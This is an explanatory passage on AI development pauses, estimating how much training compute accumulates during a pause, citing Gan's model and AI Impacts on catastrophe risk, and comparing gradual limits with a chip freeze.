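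Suppose a five-year pause limits only the size of training runs, while the number of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold. Developers would end up with about 390 times as many chips and methods about 240 times as efficient, together worth almost 100,000 times as much training compute as when the pause began. In Gan's model, the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that beats all human scientists would last 18 months at full speed, but 6.5 months after a two-year pause in which chip stocks kept growing. People would have much less time to study the most dangerous systems as they appeared.

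The chips that trained a new model could then run many copies of it. A reader of the AI Impacts essay estimates that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and might run on eight, which would allow more than a thousand copies. Those copies could speed up research if the model were good enough.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller jump. AI Impacts argues that developers learn from each large run, so an enormous run would go worse without the intermediate ones. During a pause, developers would also lose revenue, investment, staff and data from users, and they would have no better models to help with their research. AI Impacts gives the example of training a model the size of GPT-4 in 2018. Nobody knows how much weaker that model would have been, and no past technology offers a close comparison.

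A fast restart might still be safer than never pausing. In Gan's model, a two-year pause by both countries lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, even though development is faster afterwards. This is mainly because Gan assumes each year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. Gan also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the probability falls only from 99% to 79%. AI Impacts adds that safety researchers accomplish most when they can study systems close to the dangerous ones, so years of pause at a low level of capability may be worth less than extra months close to the dangerous level.

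The size of the jump also depends on how the pause ends. A government could withdraw after a change of leadership, a court could strike down a national law, or news of a rival's advance could cause a panic. AI Impacts recommends planning for the end, for example with a limit that rises gradually. If the parties let usable compute, counting better algorithms, grow at most tenfold a year, releasing the 100,000-fold increase in the example would take about five years. The parties could not rely on that schedule if the treaty collapsed suddenly.

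A chip freeze is better protection because developers would have less accumulated progress to exploit when the pause ended. If the freeze also halved the speed of algorithmic progress, the increase available after a five-year pause would be about 16-fold instead of almost 100,000-fold. Developers could use the better algorithms immediately, but they would have to wait for new chips. The wait might be months if factories had stopped making AI chips but kept their equipment, and could be years if dismantled factories had to be rebuilt.
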